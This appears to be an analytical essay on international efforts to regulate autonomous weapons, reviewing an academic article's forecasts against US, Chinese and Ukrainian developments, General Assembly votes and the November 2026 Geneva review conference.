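In August 2023, US Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. "Autonomous" can refer to navigation or coordination, so the term does not by itself mean that the drones would choose whom to attack. Small Wars Journal reports that another programme, for uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, builds legal and operational limits into the design and aims to keep the decision to use force with people.

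Policy has since moved towards fewer restrictions. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" force that aims to remove bureaucratic hurdles, Creutz reports. A month later, it stopped working with the American AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Google left Maven in 2018 without a comparable penalty. The dispute shows that the administration would not accept a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it does not show that the administration was already using them.

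Much less is known about China. Creutz mentions a robot dog armed with a machine gun, which China presented in 2024, and the Jiutian, a large drone designed to release a swarm of smaller ones. The Jiutian first flew successfully in December 2025, but the flight didn't show how its swarm would select targets. Some experts claim that China is developing autonomous weapons four or five times faster than the United States, which is hard to assess because so much of the work is secret. Evidence about Chinese operators has hardly improved since 2020.

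### Intent to automate and a norm of reduced control

The article's theory is about practice, but its country accounts cover strategies, budgets and equipment far more than the people who use the weapons. They never describe how long a Chinese, Russian or American operator has to decide, what training operators receive, or how often anyone rejects a machine's suggestion. The accounts are good evidence that all three governments want more automation, but much weaker evidence that the three armies have come to regard less human control as acceptable.

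The air defence studies examine operators, but only in a few cases, none of which involved a Chinese crew or a weapon built to attack people on the ground.

Events in Ukraine support the article's prediction that practice would move ahead of law. They do not yet show that a new norm has formed, because jamming is enough to explain why both sides wanted drones that work without a radio link. Officials' statements are more revealing. Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, which suggests that its government still sees such weapons as hard to justify. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said openly that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, so officials' reluctance to acknowledge such weapons may be weakening.

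### The choice of three states

Bode and colleagues chose China, Russia and the United States because they are among the largest developers, have shown interest in testing and using AWS, and take an active part in the UN talks. This choice makes sense for explaining why the talks stalled, but is less obvious for studying how practice creates norms, since the states that use a weapon most, or sell it most widely, may influence other armies more than the biggest spenders do.

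Türkiye is the clearest omission from the comparison, since the article opens with a Turkish weapon. The comparison also leaves out Israel, which makes the Harpy and has used Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected Hamas members, in Gaza. Creutz names Israel among the heavy investors in autonomous weapons. Ukraine's absence is easier to excuse because most of the evidence about its autonomous drones appeared after the article did. But Ukraine complicates any account in which great-power rivalry drives automation. It has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force while developing drones that may use force without human involvement. Its most pressing reason for developing them is that it is fighting a larger army that jams its signals.

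## Whether rules can be made without the three powers

Bode and colleagues did not expect the weapons convention to produce binding rules while all three powers resisted them and any one could block a decision. But they thought other states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere if one or more of them took the lead. Those states might come from the Global South, the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The article gives no date or probability, so this part of the forecast is hard to refute. If no talks begin, that may only mean that no state has taken the lead yet.

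### Two routes around the veto

One route is through the UN General Assembly, which could vote to open negotiations by a two-thirds majority, so no single state could block the decision. Bode and colleagues cite two precedents, the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty is the closer parallel because Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its text at a conference that required consensus. Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days.

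The other route is a stand-alone conference. Canada led the talks that produced the 1997 Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel mines, and Norway and Ireland led those on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Both efforts began after talks in the weapons convention had disappointed supporters of a ban.

The choice of route affects which states take part. Every UN member can join a General Assembly process, including states that want to weaken the text. The organisers of a separate conference can ask participants to accept its aim before they join, which makes a strong treaty easier to write but leaves out more of the important states. Bode and colleagues think the main developers are unlikely to sign a treaty made by either route, though they might take part in the talks.

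### What the rules would contain

According to the article, the rules could be a treaty, a political declaration or a guide to best practice. For their content, the article favours a 2021 Red Cross proposal. States would prohibit AWS whose effects are unpredictable and those designed to target human beings. They would regulate all other AWS by limiting, among other things, the types of target, how long the weapon operates and the area it covers. In October 2022, 70 states supported this combination of prohibitions and regulations in a joint statement to the General Assembly.

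Under this proposal, a navy could keep its Phalanx guns. An army could use a loitering munition that looks for tanks, but only within limits of time and place. The proposal would ban the munition if its target profile described people, whereas China's 2018 definition would not. The proposal could also ban the Russian V2U if it were set to attack people.

The cases in between are difficult. A drone that attacks vehicles will usually kill the people inside them, and a government could describe almost any weapon as aimed at objects. "Unpredictable" also needs a threshold. Bode and colleagues concede that governments would have leeway in applying such principles at home.

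### Whether a treaty matters without the main developers

The article's case for a treaty without the three powers depends on stigma. It cites John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, who described weapons bans as part of a "continuing normative process of delegitimization". On this view, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions had value even though many states that owned the weapons stayed out, because a ban makes a weapon look illegitimate and governments that keep it have to justify themselves more often. The article also cites Sauer and Reveraert, who describe how supporters of the nuclear ban try to use stigma to put moral and political pressure on states that have nuclear weapons.

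Sceptical states sometimes join a treaty later. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, then joined it in 2020. But the United States signed the treaty in 2013 and renounced its signature six years later. The treaty is also easier to accept than a ban on a weapon because it regulates sales.

Vilmer, a critic quoted in the article, argues that the nuclear ban cannot put pressure on states "convinced of the utility" of nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The article responds that the ban is still a useful part of the wider effort against nuclear weapons. Supporters can add that it has been in force only since 2021. The ban may be useful, but this is difficult to test because supporters can always say that stigma needs more time.

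Cluster munitions are a better test. In 2023 the United States, which never joined the ban, sent them to Ukraine. Several allies that had joined said they disapproved, so the treaty did have political consequences, but the US government thought sending the weapons was worth them. Armies in Ukraine have a similarly strong reason to want drones that work without a radio link. Stigma is therefore more likely to limit weapons that target people than weapons that target vehicles or missiles, which supports the Red Cross's decision to treat them differently.

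Recent withdrawals are a more serious problem than the one Vilmer raises, because they involve states that had already accepted a ban. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, lists several countries' withdrawal from the landmine treaty among recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave that treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty that year.

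Defenders of the treaties can answer that five of more than 160 states left, and that they did so openly, giving their reasons. The norm still matters if governments feel they have to explain why they are abandoning it. But the states that left were the ones that thought they might soon need the mines. A ban on AWS could lose the same members for the same reason.

Verification is another difficulty. The article acknowledges that nuclear disarmament and AWS regulation differ on this point, but does not say how inspectors would check a weapon whose autonomy may be only a software setting. The landmine treaty relies largely on states' own reports, so a treaty can be worth having without intrusive inspections. Investigators can also learn something from wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, though much less if a drone merely had its radio switched off.

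Bode and colleagues' theory that weapons practice creates norms raises a further doubt, because a treaty among states that neither build nor use AWS would leave most of that practice unchanged. They partly accept this, writing that new principles will succeed only to the extent that they engage with norms already set in practice. Members could still affect practice indirectly, for example by refusing to export components or to take part in operations that use the weapons. That would require some members with an arms industry or important alliances, so which states joined would matter more than how many.

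### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice, once in its First Committee, which includes all member states, and then in a plenary session. The totals below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | Against | In favour |
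| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Did not vote against | Against | In favour |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Did not vote against | Against | Against |

In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

None of these resolutions opened negotiations. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second set up informal consultations in New York. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, an analysis by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes the General Assembly as a place for "moral and political pressure", and states have so far used it that way. The US vote in 2025 was still a real change, because the United States had voted for the two earlier resolutions and now opposed one alongside Russia, a year before the two countries weakened the expert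 group's text.

There may already be enough votes for a treaty process. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Abstentions do not count towards a two-thirds majority, so 98 votes in favour would be enough unless 50 or more states voted against. But states that support a binding instrument may not be willing to negotiate one without the major military powers, and governments have not yet voted on doing so.

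### The expert group's text of September 2026

Within the weapons convention, states had given the expert group a more specific task in 2023, asking it to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument" and report by the end of 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing for other delegations, notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

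According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report still characterises LAWS, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If the final report kept that approach, China accepted a much wider description than its own five features, though only in a non-binding text.

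American and Russian diplomats had removed safeguards on reliability and ethics, and the final report also dropped references to explainability and traceability. Without those properties in a weapon, investigators would find it harder to work out why it attacked something. The group also narrowed the scope from international law to international humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law and with it much of the law on police use of force.

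Of the losses, the deletion of references to design and development matters most for the article's argument. Rules that cover only use would apply to a weapon only after its makers had chosen its target profile and data.

Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then 76 states supported starting them. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties, a majority that would have been enough in most forums.

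### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year. In a video message, he asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

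Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that a group of treaty supporters led by Ireland proposed three negotiating sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama joined Ireland in pressing for negotiations. Løvold reports that about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline, while a clear majority backed a proposal that allowed until 2028.

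Procedural disputes took up the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers, and Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia had blocked the opening over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda and worked informally all week. The AutoNorms comparison describes similar Russian tactics at two meetings in 2022. Rauf adds that many delegations regard the EU as hypocritical for speaking forcefully about Ukraine and saying little about Gaza, so some of them may have sympathized with Russia's objection.

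According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, states finally agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed:

- **Thursday evening:** the proposal to "negotiate" a "protocol" was still on the table, but so were "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives. A further passage suggested that the text would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".
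- **Friday:** a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Later versions mixed binding and non-binding provisions.
- **Saturday, about 2 a.m.:** the draft now said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
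- **Saturday, about 3.30 a.m.:** "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Delegates said informally that the Russian head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the supporters' concessions during the night could not have won Russia over unless they dropped the word "negotiations", as they eventually did.

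The American role is less clear. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible for weakening the text. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since the United States could work for an agreement and still refuse a binding one. It had proposed five more years of talks but accepted two.

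Bot Mutiny also reports that China, Iran and many European states said they supported or would accept a new protocol. This fits China's earlier position, and China risked little by saying so while Russia was certain to object. The conference did not show whether China would have accepted a text that restricted weapons it is developing.

The totals may also overstate support among other states. France and Germany signed an October call for a strict negotiating mandate but, according to the same report, were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement in November.

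### How much the new mandate changes

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

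Earlier mandates are a better measure of progress than these reactions. In 2021, after a review conference that Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, also described as a failure, states told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they returned to the verb "elaborate" but asked for an instrument, which is a more definite goal. Any binding rule still needs the consent of Russia and the United States, and at this pace the weapons will change much faster than the mandates.

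The first half of the article's forecast has therefore held up well, but the second has not yet come true, because no state has opened a rival negotiation in the nearly four years since the article appeared.

### Leaving the convention or staying

The open calls to leave come mostly from campaigners and scholars. Løvold writes that states serious about protecting people will now have to act elsewhere, and quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who thinks the outcome raises doubts about whether the present forum is viable. Rauf says the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to go outside the convention, but expects their decision to depend on what the 2027 and 2028 talks produce.

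The likely leaders are Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and Panama. Ireland helped lead the cluster munitions talks and led the November push, and the other three would give a new process the Global South support hoped for in the article. Project Ploughshares notes that regional groups in Latin America and Africa have already issued joint statements calling for regulation.

The case for staying in the convention is reasonable. The September text has the consent of all three powers, and supporters would probably lose that consent if they left. Russia would not follow them, and China prefers the convention. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom might also stay, which would leave the new treaty with few members that build advanced weapons. An unsure government can now say it wants to see what the mandate produces by 2028.

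But waiting has a drawback if Bode and colleagues are right that practice creates norms, because two more years of war will make drones without operators more familiar. The convention has also become a poor place to get work done. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and omitted the general debate, according to the *CCW Report*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

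States could take part in the Geneva talks and ask the General Assembly to open negotiations at the same time. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear bans, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. On that estimate, talks that began in early 2027 could produce a text before the convention's mandate runs out. Opponents might use the General Assembly negotiations as an excuse to stop cooperating in Geneva, but they have conceded so little there that states should give this risk little weight.
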